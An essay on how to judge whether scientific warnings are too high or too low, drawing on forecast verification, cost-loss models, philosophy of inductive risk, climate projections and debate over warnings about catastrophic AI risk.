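# When Scientists Warn Too Much or Too Little: Costs, Credibility and the Case of AI Risk

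## What it means for a warning to be too high or too low

A scientific warning is a public statement by scientists that a harm will or may happen. They usually indicate how likely or how bad the harm is, and often ask somebody to act. Scientists who overstate the danger may cause people to waste money and effort, and fewer people may listen the next time. Understating the danger, or keeping quiet about it, may leave people exposed to a harm they could have avoided.

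Much of the difficulty comes from who gives the warning. A scientific advocacy community is a group of researchers who study a harm and also publicly urge action against it. An outsider can reasonably wonder whether the researchers' wish for action has raised their estimate of the harm, or whether fear of looking like campaigners has lowered it. The community risks losing credibility, the weight an audience gives to its next warning. Because credibility depends on the audience's judgment, it can be much lower or higher than the group's record warrants.

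Five such communities have enough history to study. Since the 1970s climate scientists have projected how far greenhouse gases would warm the planet. In 1983 a group of atmospheric scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the Earth after a nuclear war, an effect they called nuclear winter. From 1950 on, medical researchers published evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. In the 1990s programmers warned of the Y2K problem, in which computers that stored the year as two digits might fail when 1999 became 2000. Epidemiologists have repeatedly had to estimate early in an outbreak how many people a new virus would kill. Researchers who now warn about advanced AI face the same choices, but with much less history to draw on.

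### Four possible outcomes

Flood forecasters can assess their warnings by sorting every case according to whether they gave a warning and whether the flood came. Newcastle University's teaching page *Contingency Table* describes this method.

| | Harm occurred | No harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning | Miss | Correct negative |

The counts in the boxes give the probability of detection, which is hits divided by hits plus misses, and the false alarm ratio, which is false alarms divided by all warnings. Improving one usually worsens the other, since a forecaster who warns every day will detect every flood but also raise many false alarms. The share of correct calls is a poor substitute for either measure because, as Florida State University's *Forecast Verification* points out, it gives little idea of skill when the event is rare. If a flood comes one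 day a year, a forecaster who never warns is right on 364 days out of 365 but misses every flood.

The same terms apply to scientific warnings. A false alarm is a warning after which the harm did not occur, whether or not the warning was justified. A miss is a harm that occurred without an adequate warning. Floods are frequent enough to provide cases for all four boxes, but a community that warns about a new kind of harm may have only one case. Worse, the boxes don't record probability. If no disaster happens, a scientist who put the chance at 5% and one who put it at 95% are both counted under "false alarm", although the first thought that outcome the most likely.

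### The boy who cried "5% chance of wolf"

In Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022), a boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. On the second day he hears rustling and shouts the same thing, and only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all. Woods's moral is that people should expect many false alarms before a rare catastrophe and should not treat them as strong evidence that it isn't coming.

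Woods's advice is sound for the second day but would be bad for the sixtieth. If the chance of a wolf is 5% a day, the probability of two quiet days in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If the chance is only 1%, the probability is about 98%. Two quiet days therefore give the villagers almost no reason to prefer one number to the other. But a run of 59 quiet days has less than a 5% probability if the boy's figure of 5% is right, and about a 55% probability if the true chance is 1%. By then the villagers can fairly conclude that his number is too high.

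Woods also tells the reader that the boy's estimate is sensible, which the villagers do not know. The wolf's arrival does not prove this, because a wolf can turn up on a day when the right estimate was one in a thousand.

A reader who commented on the *Parable* pointed out that the boy's cry is ambiguous. He might mean that every evening carries a 5% risk, in which case villagers who panic have misunderstood him. Or he might cry out whenever his estimate passes 5%. In that case up to nineteen cries in twenty could be false alarms, and the villagers will come to ignore him.

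### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if 10% predictions come true about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting and quotes the UK Met Office's point that one dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, because the forecast leaves a 20% chance of no rain. Checking whether 80% was too high or too low requires results from many days with that forecast.

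They also reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. On 15 of those days the forecaster put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained on eight of them. Taken together, those 15 forecasts were, if anything, slightly low, although each of the seven dry days could look like a small false alarm on its own.

Calibration is still a weak test. Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats it as a property of a whole group of forecasts and calls it a minimal "sanity check". A forecaster who fails it is doing something wrong, but one who passes may be of little use. Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) gives an example in which it rains every second day. One forecaster gives 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, and another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score,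 which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, does distinguish them, since it is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 theorem that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does.

Most warnings about unprecedented harms cannot be put even to this weak test, because there will be no long series of nuclear wars, or of planets with rising carbon dioxide, to compare them with. It helps to check how the same scientists did on smaller and more frequent questions, but their skill on those may not carry over to the large one.

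### Two tests for one estimate

A warning can be too high or too low compared with what happened, or compared with what the evidence available at the time supported, and each comparison needs its own test. False alarms and misses are judged by the outcome. Over-warning means stating a harm as larger or likelier than the evidence available at the time supported. Under-warning means stating it as smaller or less likely than that evidence supported, or staying silent about it.

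A warning can fail the outcome test but still pass the evidence test, as the warning about saccharin did. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after researchers found that it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats appears not to operate in humans, and regulators dropped the label. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, count the case as a genuine false alarm but still defend the decision, because nobody in 1977 could have known that rats were a special case.

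A warning can also be too high when the danger turns out to be real. If Woods's boy had heard some rustling and shouted that a wolf was certainly there, he would have over-warned even if, by luck, a wolf had been there.

The evidence test should compare a warning with the evidence available when it was given. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to sterilise canned bacon with radiation, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Hansen and Tickner call that decision completely reasonable. By 1981 the World Health Organization had reviewed the research and concluded that food irradiated below a set dose was safe to eat. The same warning to consumers would therefore have had better support in 1968 than in 1982.

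Each test has a weakness. The outcome test works well on quantities, such as degrees of warming, and on long runs of forecasts, but it can barely test a single probability, because one event can strictly refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. The evidence test applies to any warning, but somebody has to reconstruct what was known and decide which estimates were defensible when the experts of the day disagreed. This is hard for people who know the outcome, because they are prone to outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known at the time. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) studied this bias in people who, like a historian of warnings, knew the outcome as well as everything the decision maker had known.

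### Warnings with an "if" in them

Many scientific warnings are conditional projections, which estimate what will happen if stated conditions hold, such as no one taking precautions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes projections from predictions in the glossary of its sixth assessment, *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, because projections depend on assumptions that may or may not come true. An earlier glossary, IPCC (2014), describes scenarios with no new climate policy as counterfactuals that show how emissions would change without further effort, and explicitly not as predictions.

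If a projection's condition is not met, the absence of the harm does not show that the projection was wrong. A doctor who warns a patient that an infection will spread if untreated is not wrong when the patient takes antibiotics and recovers.

In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published three projections of warming, each assuming different future emissions, and the results featured in testimony to the US Congress. Hansen's team called the middle projection, Scenario B, "perhaps the most plausible". In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared Scenario B with temperatures up to 2017 and found that it had overstated the warming by about 54%.

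They then asked how much of the error lay in the "if". Climate scientists measure the push that gases and other influences give to the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre, and call it forcing. Hausfather and colleagues divided the temperature change by the change in human-caused forcing, both for the model and for the real world, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

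implied warming = 3.7 × (temperature change ÷ change in forcing)

This method gives two models the same score if they show the same warming per unit of forcing, even if they were run with different forecasts of emissions growth. It assumes that warming rises in proportion to forcing, and it works badly for scenarios whose forcing departs sharply from reality. On this measure, Scenario B was consistent with observations. Its forcing had grown 27% faster than the real forcing, mostly because the 1988 paper assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases.

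Whether Scenario B was "too high" therefore depends on the claim being tested. Its account of how the climate responds to a given push held up, but it forecast 50% too much warming by 2017. Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody should expect climate modellers to foresee emissions, which depend on economics and politics. That is a fair point about the model but a less convincing defence of a warning. Calling one scenario the most plausible is also a forecast, so a scientist can over-warn by assuming emissions that are too high, even if the model correctly predicts their effects. Whether Hansen's assumptions about methane were reasonable in 1988 is a question for the evidence test, since later temperatures cannot settle it.

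A conditional warning is hardest to judge when it leads people to act. A precaution that works removes the evidence that it was needed, a problem sometimes called the prevention paradox.

### Why past cases are a skewed sample

One problem with counting how many past warnings were too high is that people remember the ones that went badly wrong, in either direction. Warnings that turned out about right make dull stories, so they are less likely to be counted.

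Collections of cases inherit this. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, consisted entirely of dangers that people had ignored. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. Critics of regulation, meanwhile, had been compiling lists of their own, full of scares that they considered baseless. Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 entries, mostly from a handful of such works, and checked each against the scientific reviews, using a definition that Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had worked out earlier. Their case-by-case list comes to this:

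| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No regulator ever acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 |
| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four are saccharin, food irradiation, the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers. The review is good evidence that critics' lists are unreliable, since they included acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. It is much weaker evidence about how often warnings fail, because the 88 cases are alleged false alarms and nobody knows how many warnings there were in all. The definition also counts only alarms that led to regulation,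 so it excludes a claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, which no government acted on but which a study of credibility should include.

The 32 unsettled cases pose a different problem because their outcomes may not be known yet. Cancers can take decades to appear. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, most reviews of mobile phones had found no probable harm from less than ten years of use, but could not draw conclusions about longer use. Anyone who called that warning a false alarm was treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. Later evidence sometimes contradicts the sceptics. Two books of the mid-1990s described acid rain as little or no threat to American forests, but in 1996 a federal assessment reported damage to high-altitude spruce and fir.

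People can also easily be wrong about who gave a warning. In 1998 a small study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Many parents were frightened and British vaccination rates fell, but health agencies around the world kept recommending the vaccine. Calling this a false alarm by scientists blames a whole profession for one team's work and the attention it received. A commenter on Woods's story made a similar point about catastrophic risks, where many people give warnings, each with a different probability.

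The same thing happened, less dramatically, to climate models. Hansen's 1988 projections drew heavy press attention on their thirtieth anniversary, and critics cited their excess warmth as evidence against the field. Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections published from 1970 onwards. On temperature alone, ten were consistent with what followed, four ran too warm, including two of Hansen's, and three ran too cool. After correcting for differences between projected and actual forcing, 14 were consistent.

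## Weighing the cost of a false alarm against the cost of silence

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss model to work out when a possible harm is worth preparing for. A precaution costs C. People who go without it lose L if the harm comes and nothing if it doesn't.

| | Harm comes | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

People who take the precaution pay C whatever happens. People who do nothing lose L with probability p, which averages out at p × L. The precaution is therefore worth its cost when

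p × L > C

or, dividing both sides by L, when p is greater than C ÷ L. Here L covers only the loss that the precaution would avoid. If sandbags would save half of what a flood would ruin, L is the value of that half.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each give up an hour's work at $10 lose $60, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. C ÷ L is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten shouts could then be false alarms. The villagers gave up after two or three, which was much too soon unless they had worked out that he was lying. At these prices a 5% chance of a wolf would not justify a shout, but the boy in Woods's version was right to shout because his wolf ate people.

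### How many false alarms are worth raising

The rule implies a limit on useful false alarms. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a wasted run up the hill, the village can answer ninety-nine needless calls and one real one and still break even. Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, uses this ratio to argue that a sensible person will raise a good many false alarms, and that people are far too afraid of having "cried wolf" even once. As in Woods's story, most good warnings of unlikely harms will turn out to be false alarms. Grace also worries that an alarmist could use this reasoning to excuse any number of failed warnings, and thinks the remedy is to score people's track records.

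Ninety-nine false alarms in 100 warnings is a ceiling, however, and most good warners should have far fewer. Roulston and Smith show that if a reliable forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share of warnings that prove false is half of one minus the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, just under half of the warnings fail, because near-certain warnings are mixed in with doubtful ones. The share is higher for rare harms, where most estimates are low. But someone whose warnings failed 99 times in 100 would be either issuing almost all of them at the threshold or overestimating the danger.

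One reply to Grace is that the person who raises the alarm may not be the one who has to respond to it. The shepherd loses his sheep if a wolf comes, but his neighbours have to run whenever he calls. Suppose the flock is worth a hundred runs to him and only ten to them. He may then gain by raising a twentieth false alarm when they would do better to stay at home, and then nobody answers the twenty-first call even if there is a wolf. Scientists who warn are often in the shepherd's position. They have studied the harm and may care about it more than most people do, while others pay for the precautions. The cost-loss rule doesn't specify whose C and L to use.

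It also minimises only the average loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculated how the best policy changes for someone who mainly fears a ruinous month. In his example, a freeze comes on one day in thirty, costs 1 if people are unprepared, and costs 0.1 to prepare for. With a moderately skilful forecasting system, the policy with the lowest average loss raises a false alarm on 8% of the days without a freeze. The policy that best limits the damage in a very bad month raises one on 23% of those days, but catches about three quarters of the freezes instead of about half.

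Forecasting skill typically fades as events get rarer. For extremely rare harms, he therefore found that warnings reduce the average loss only if forecasters give them much less often than the harm occurs. People who care mostly about avoiding the largest losses can justify more frequent warnings.

### Whether scientists should do the weighing

The forecaster in these examples already has a probability. Scientists often have to decide first whether the evidence is strong enough to say that a harm is real. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on values as well as evidence. No evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal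 dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had been that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

Inductive risk is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a scientific claim. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas traces the term to a 1965 essay by Carl Hempel, who applied it to scientists' decision to accept or reject a hypothesis. She extends it to every step leading up to that decision. Toxicologists who choose a stricter standard of statistical significance, for example, get fewer false positives but more false negatives. They can reduce both only by running a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

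Her main case, which she also describes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers gave rats three different doses for two years and then compared slides of their livers with those of undosed rats. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many of the rats had cancer. Calling a doubtful patch of tissue cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks leaving people exposed. The state of Maine weakened its water standards after an industry-sponsored re-reading of the slides in the 1990s.

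High stakes still do not justify raising an estimate. Hempel held that value judgments can neither support nor undermine a hypothesis, and Douglas agrees. Values help settle how much evidence is enough to accept one. A toxicologist who believes the chance of cancer is 5% is weighing inductive risk when she says that is worth acting on, but she would be over-warning if she announced 20%.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought scientists should leave it to others to weigh the consequences of error. Suppose a scientist has to judge whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor who will inject children needs to be surer of this than a vet who will inject monkeys, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis will serve one of them badly. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for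 everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey's solution was to give the doctor and the vet the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

The shepherd could likewise give his neighbours a probability. A weather forecaster who issues only a yes-or-no warning makes hidden assumptions about the costs and losses of everyone who hears it, and about how many false alarms they will tolerate. Roulston and Smith argue that forecasters should publish only probabilities unless they are prepared to state and justify those assumptions.

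Rudner had already argued against this view before Jeffrey wrote. He said that reporting a probability of 5% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which also requires a value judgment. Douglas repeats the argument and writes that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics never addressed it. Jeffrey did address it, in a single paragraph, where he answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities or any others. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that they might be fatal to it.

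The regress seems to matter less at each step. A choice between "safe" and "dangerous" can decide what a listener does, but a choice between 5% and 6% rarely will. Douglas's practical objections are harder to answer. A reported probability already depends on earlier judgments, such as what to count as a tumour, and the scientists may be unable to say how much these could have changed it. Epidemiologists who rely on death certificates know that some are wrong, but for rare diseases they don't know how many. Policy makers also need a climatologist to interpret raw temperature records, and they are likely to treat the interpretation as authoritative.

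In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments, arguing in part that public decisions differ from private ones.

A scientific advocacy community cannot fully follow Jeffrey, since its members urge action and must have weighed costs and losses to decide on it. But they can state their probability estimate separately from their advice, and name the costs and losses that make them think the risk is worth acting on. A listener who weighs those differently can then still use the estimate.

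### Adding the cost to credibility

In the basic rule, a false alarm costs only C. But people who have acted on a false alarm may ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith accounted for this by assuming that fewer people comply when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, every forecast probability is equally common and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, so a forecaster who warns only above 70% gets 70% compliance. If precautions cost very little, the basic rule would have the forecaster warn at almost any probability, but in this version the best threshold is 1 ÷ √3, or about 58%.

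The UK Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. Some of that match must be luck, since Roulston and Smith say the real relation between threshold and compliance is poorly understood. They also tried a more general version of their model, in which high probabilities could be rarer and audiences more or less tolerant of false alarms. Raising the threshold helped most when the precaution cost only 1% of the loss, high probabilities were almost as common as low ones, and people were only slightly intolerant of false alarms. It then cut the average cost by more than half. If the harm was rare and the audience very intolerant, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because people would act only on near-certain warnings and forecasters could rarely give one.

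In *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020) studied a similar problem faced by public agencies, prompted by the World Health Organization's search for effective ways to alert countries to pandemics.

A much simpler model is enough to show how credibility can reverse a decision. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers, and it needs five quantities besides p, L and C:

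- q is the share of the audience that acts on the warning.
- V is the value of future warnings per unit of credibility.
- f is the credibility that a false alarm loses.
- h is the credibility that a correct warning gains.
- m is the credibility that silence loses if the harm then comes.

If the community warns, a share q of the audience acts, and the average benefit is q(pL − C). The community's credibility rises by h if the harm comes and falls by f if it doesn't. If the community stays silent, its credibility falls by m if the harm comes and otherwise stays where it was. Subtracting the result of silence from the result of warning gives the condition for speaking up:

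q(pL − C) + V[p(h + m) − (1 − p)f] > 0

Let p be 0.05, L 1,000, C 10, q 0.5, f 0.2, and h and m both 0.3. The direct benefit is 0.5 × (50 − 10) = 20. The credibility term in square brackets is 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.95 × 0.2 = −0.16. A warning therefore loses the community some credibility on average, even though its 5% estimate is right, and whether to give one depends on V.

| V | Result of warning at p = 5% | Lowest probability worth a warning |
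|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20 | 1% |
| 40 | +13.6 | 2.4% |
| 125 | 0 | 5% |
| 400 | −44 | 10.4% |

The loss is a hundred times the cost of the precaution in every row, and the 5% chance is five times the minimum the cost-loss rule requires. At V = 400 the community would still do better to hold back, so a large loss alone is not enough to justify a warning.

If V stayed at 400, the warning would become worthwhile only once L reached about 2,760. But V may well grow with L, because a group that warns of catastrophes needs its credibility mainly to warn of other catastrophes. If V is always more than about 16% of L in this example, no increase in L makes the warning worthwhile.

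Some harms are even worse for the warner. If the precaution works so well that a correct warning looks like a false alarm, the break-even V drops from 125 to about 108. If the harm would kill everyone, leaving nobody to credit those who warned or blame those who didn't, the break-even V drops to about 105.

This is a poor general excuse for silence. A community that keeps quiet about a 5% chance of serious harm is warning too little, and it is also deciding for the people at risk without telling them. It can easily overstate V, too, since scientists may confuse the public value of their future warnings, which is all V should count, with the value of their own reputations.

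The value of f can also change. If the community announced the 5% as a number and people understood it, the loss from a false alarm might be 0.05 instead of 0.2. The result at V = 400 would then change from −44 to +13. Studies of audiences are needed to estimate f, h and m.

### When the possible loss is enormous

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people dismiss catastrophic risks much too easily. He holds that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and focus on the harms AI was already doing.

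Price's main comparison is with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost with its crew of seven in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100, far closer to the shuttles' eventual record of two fatal losses in 135 flights.

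Price thinks the standard for AI should be at least as strict as in commercial aviation, which by his rough count has one serious accident in ten million flights. In a criminal trial, he says, the prosecution bears the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. He thinks that when a catastrophe is possible, the burden falls on those who want to dismiss the risk. Even experts who dismiss it, he says, should ask how likely they are to be wrong.

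In cost-loss terms, C ÷ L becomes tiny when L is enormous. A one in ten million chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives. This is ample reason to pay researchers to look into the danger, but it would not justify a precaution that itself caused more than 800 deaths. (Price's figure is also a rate per flight, and it is unclear what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI.) His argument is therefore a strong one against dismissing a risk unexamined but a much weaker guide to what to do about it, because C can be anything from the cost of a research project to the cost of giving up a technology.

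Precautions can also be dangerous. The American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 exposed people to the side effects of a vaccine against an epidemic that never came. Suppose a precaution has its own probability s of causing a loss as large as L. Then it is worth taking only when

pL > C + sL, or p − s > C ÷ L

When L is huge, C ÷ L is close to zero, and the choice depends on whether p is greater than s. The size of the catastrophe then no longer helps people decide, and they have to compare two small probabilities that they may not know well. Price's asymmetry holds when only inaction could be catastrophic, and anyone who relies on it to justify an expensive or drastic precaution has to show that this is so.

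Preparing for the worst case doesn't solve the problem. Jeffrey discussed one such rule, the minimax criterion, under which people choose the option with the smallest maximum risk. He called it "an unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general policy. He granted that it is sometimes right, but said nobody had explained when.

Critics can also object that the probabilities of an AI catastrophe are guesswork. Price answers that *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers constantly have to use contested expert judgments because doing nothing is also a choice. This is fair, although the *Challenger* engineers were judging a machine that they had designed and that had already flown.

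The objection from tiny probabilities is more awkward for him. If someone can claim as large a loss as they like, p × L will exceed any cost, however small p is, and the rule will forbid almost everything. Writers on existential risk call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes faith a good bet. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Socrates' defence of inquiry. He calculated, "for amusement", that inquiry is rational even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning anything, if knowledge is valuable enough.

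Price calls the objection reasonable and gives two answers. He says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. If those probabilities are sound, the AI case escapes the objection, but the slogan no longer applies as widely. Experts can't reliably tell one in ten million from one in a billion, and that difference changes p × L by a factor of a hundred. A bar that low works only for warners whose estimates the audience has some reason to trust, and they can lose that trust by raising too many false alarms.

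## How consensus reports came to understate some climate harms

Critics have accused climate scientists of alarmism since the late 1980s. A smaller group, including historians of science and some climate scientists, argues that official reports have played down several dangers. Both claims can be tested because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published projections since 1990, and many are now old enough to check.

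That organisation is the IPCC, which the United Nations set up in 1988. Every five to eight years, hundreds of volunteer scientists review published studies and write an assessment. The IPCC does no research of its own. One working group covers the physical climate, another the effects on people and nature, and a third the ways to cut emissions. The reports use a fixed scale of words for probabilities, in which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. Government delegates approve the final summary line by line.

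### How agreement can lower an estimate

Suppose most experts think the answer to a question is between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone will accept 1 to 10 as possible, but only a few will accept 100, so the group reports 1 to 10. This example comes from *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a Scientific American article about *Discerning Experts*, a book on how scientists write assessments.

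If each expert accepts a range, the range they all accept runs from the highest of their lower limits to the lowest of their upper limits. This rule excludes low values as readily as high ones. If the dissenters had said 0.1 to 10, the group would still have reported 1 to 10. The rule understates climate harms only because the experts disagree about them mostly at the high end.

The missing high end can matter a lot to anyone deciding on precautions. In a made-up example, eight of ten experts are sure the damage will be 5. The other two think 5 is most likely but see a 10% chance of 100. Averaging all ten forecasts gives a 2% chance of 100 and raises the expected damage from 5 to 6.9. By the cost-loss rule, a precaution that helps only in the extreme case is worth taking if it costs less than 2% of the loss it would prevent, but someone who read only the agreed range would never consider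 it.

Many scientists want to agree because they fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it to justify doing nothing. Many also believe that overestimating a threat would damage their credibility much more than underestimating it would. When the data conflict, some would rather give no estimate. Researchers writing in Scientific American found no fraud or deliberate manipulation in the assessments they studied, and thought the reports reflected the experts' views. They saw the same tendency towards low estimates in assessments of acid rain and the ozone hole, but cautioned that nobody can tell whether these pressures shaped a particular report without examining it closely.

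### Sea level

As the world warms, seas rise because water expands as it heats, mountain glaciers melt, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica lose ice to the ocean. Scientists can calculate expansion and glacier melt reasonably well. Ice sheet loss is harder to calculate because much of it happens where fast-moving streams of ice slide into the sea, and older models did not represent that movement well.

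Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, collected 74 studies that projected sea level and set them beside the IPCC's reports. The IPCC's own ranges for the end of this century were:

| IPCC report | Projected rise (metres) | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31 to 1.10 | Extremes across all scenarios |
| 1996 | 0.13 to 0.94 | Extremes across all scenarios |
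| 2001 | 0.09 to 0.88 | Extremes across all scenarios |
| 2007 | 0.18 to 0.59 | 5% to 95% of model results, without faster ice flow |
| 2013 | 0.26 to 0.82 | The "likely" range, at least 66% |

An early comparison found that sea level was rising faster than the IPCC's 2001 report had projected. In *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections*, Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues (2007) reported that satellites had measured a rise of 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate was below 2 mm. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)* gives that estimate as 1.9 mm, so the sea was rising about 70% faster than projected. Rahmstorf's team warned that natural swings over a decade could explain much of the gap in so short a record. They also attributed most of the rapid rise to warming water and melting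 mountain glaciers, so the ice sheets were not yet the main cause.

Ice sheets became the main problem in the 2007 report. In the years before it, glaciologists had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than their models predicted. Losing the whole sheet could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. The IPCC could have used the flawed models with caveats or collected rough estimates from simpler methods, and it also considered presenting its figures as a probable lower limit. Instead, it assumed that ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate and left any further acceleration out of the figures.

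The IPCC (2007) disclosed the omission, labelling the sea-level figures in its summary "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". It estimated that if the flow increased in step with global temperature, the upper limit would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 m, but said the process was not understood well enough to give a likelihood or a best estimate. It also estimated that if the recent acceleration in flow proved temporary, the projection would fall by only 0.02 m. The known sources of error could therefore make the projection too low by much more than they could make it too high.

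Many readers saw only that the top figure had dropped from 0.88 m to 0.59 m. RealClimate (2007), a blog run by climate scientists, corrected news stories reporting that the IPCC had cut its projection, some of which gave the wrong number.

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) attributes that decision partly to new information, which had made the old models less believable, and partly to how the IPCC chose its authors and how they worked together. Several IPCC authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgment possible at the time. On the evidence test, I think they were right to say they had no best estimate, but a range with a precise top figure gave the public a different impression. Calling it a lower limit, which they had considered, would have been more accurate.

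Garner and colleagues found that, for high emissions, most individual studies' upper estimates of sea-level rise by 2100 exceeded the IPCC's. Estimates published since 2013 run as high as 2.5 m. The gap is weaker evidence of understatement than it looks, because the IPCC's 2013 range leaves out roughly the top sixth of the probability, which many individual studies include, and nobody will know until 2100 whether the higher figures were right. Garner and colleagues list other explanations for the gap, including the IPCC's reliance on models that respond little to changes in the ice sheets.

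The IPCC's sea-level projections have done better in more recent checks against measurements. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 comparison with the 1996 report, which projected a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years. The sea rose 9 cm. But the report underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 cm, and its total was close partly by luck. Slangen (2022) found the 2013 projections highly consistent with observations from 2007 to 2018. According to measurements up to 2025, the sea has risen by an average of 3.4 mm a year since 1993 and about 3.8 mm a year since 2018.

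The IPCC has also changed how it presents the extreme case. Its sixth assessment still gives a "likely" range, but its graph *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900* has a separate dashed line for ice-sheet processes that the IPCC considers improbable but cannot rule out. Under very high emissions, that line approaches 2 m by 2100. Experts could agree that 2 m was possible, though they could never have agreed on a single range that reached it.

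### Erring on the side of least drama

Sea level is the best-documented example in the broader argument of *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013). They reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations and found that, from the second report onwards, the projections had been about right or too low. Arctic summer sea ice had shrunk faster than in any of the models assessed in 2007. No IPCC projection had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost might release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

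"Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?" argues that scientists who can defend two estimates tend to prefer the less alarming one. It attributes this to the value scientists place on restraint and objectivity, which a frightening result seems to violate. They therefore demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. Critics reinforce the tendency by punishing exaggeration much more than understatement.

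To show that politics could not be the whole cause, they turned to a dispute that was not political. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, though no industry stood to lose money if it was true. One palaeontologist said that his colleagues favoured the hypothesis with "minimum astonishment".

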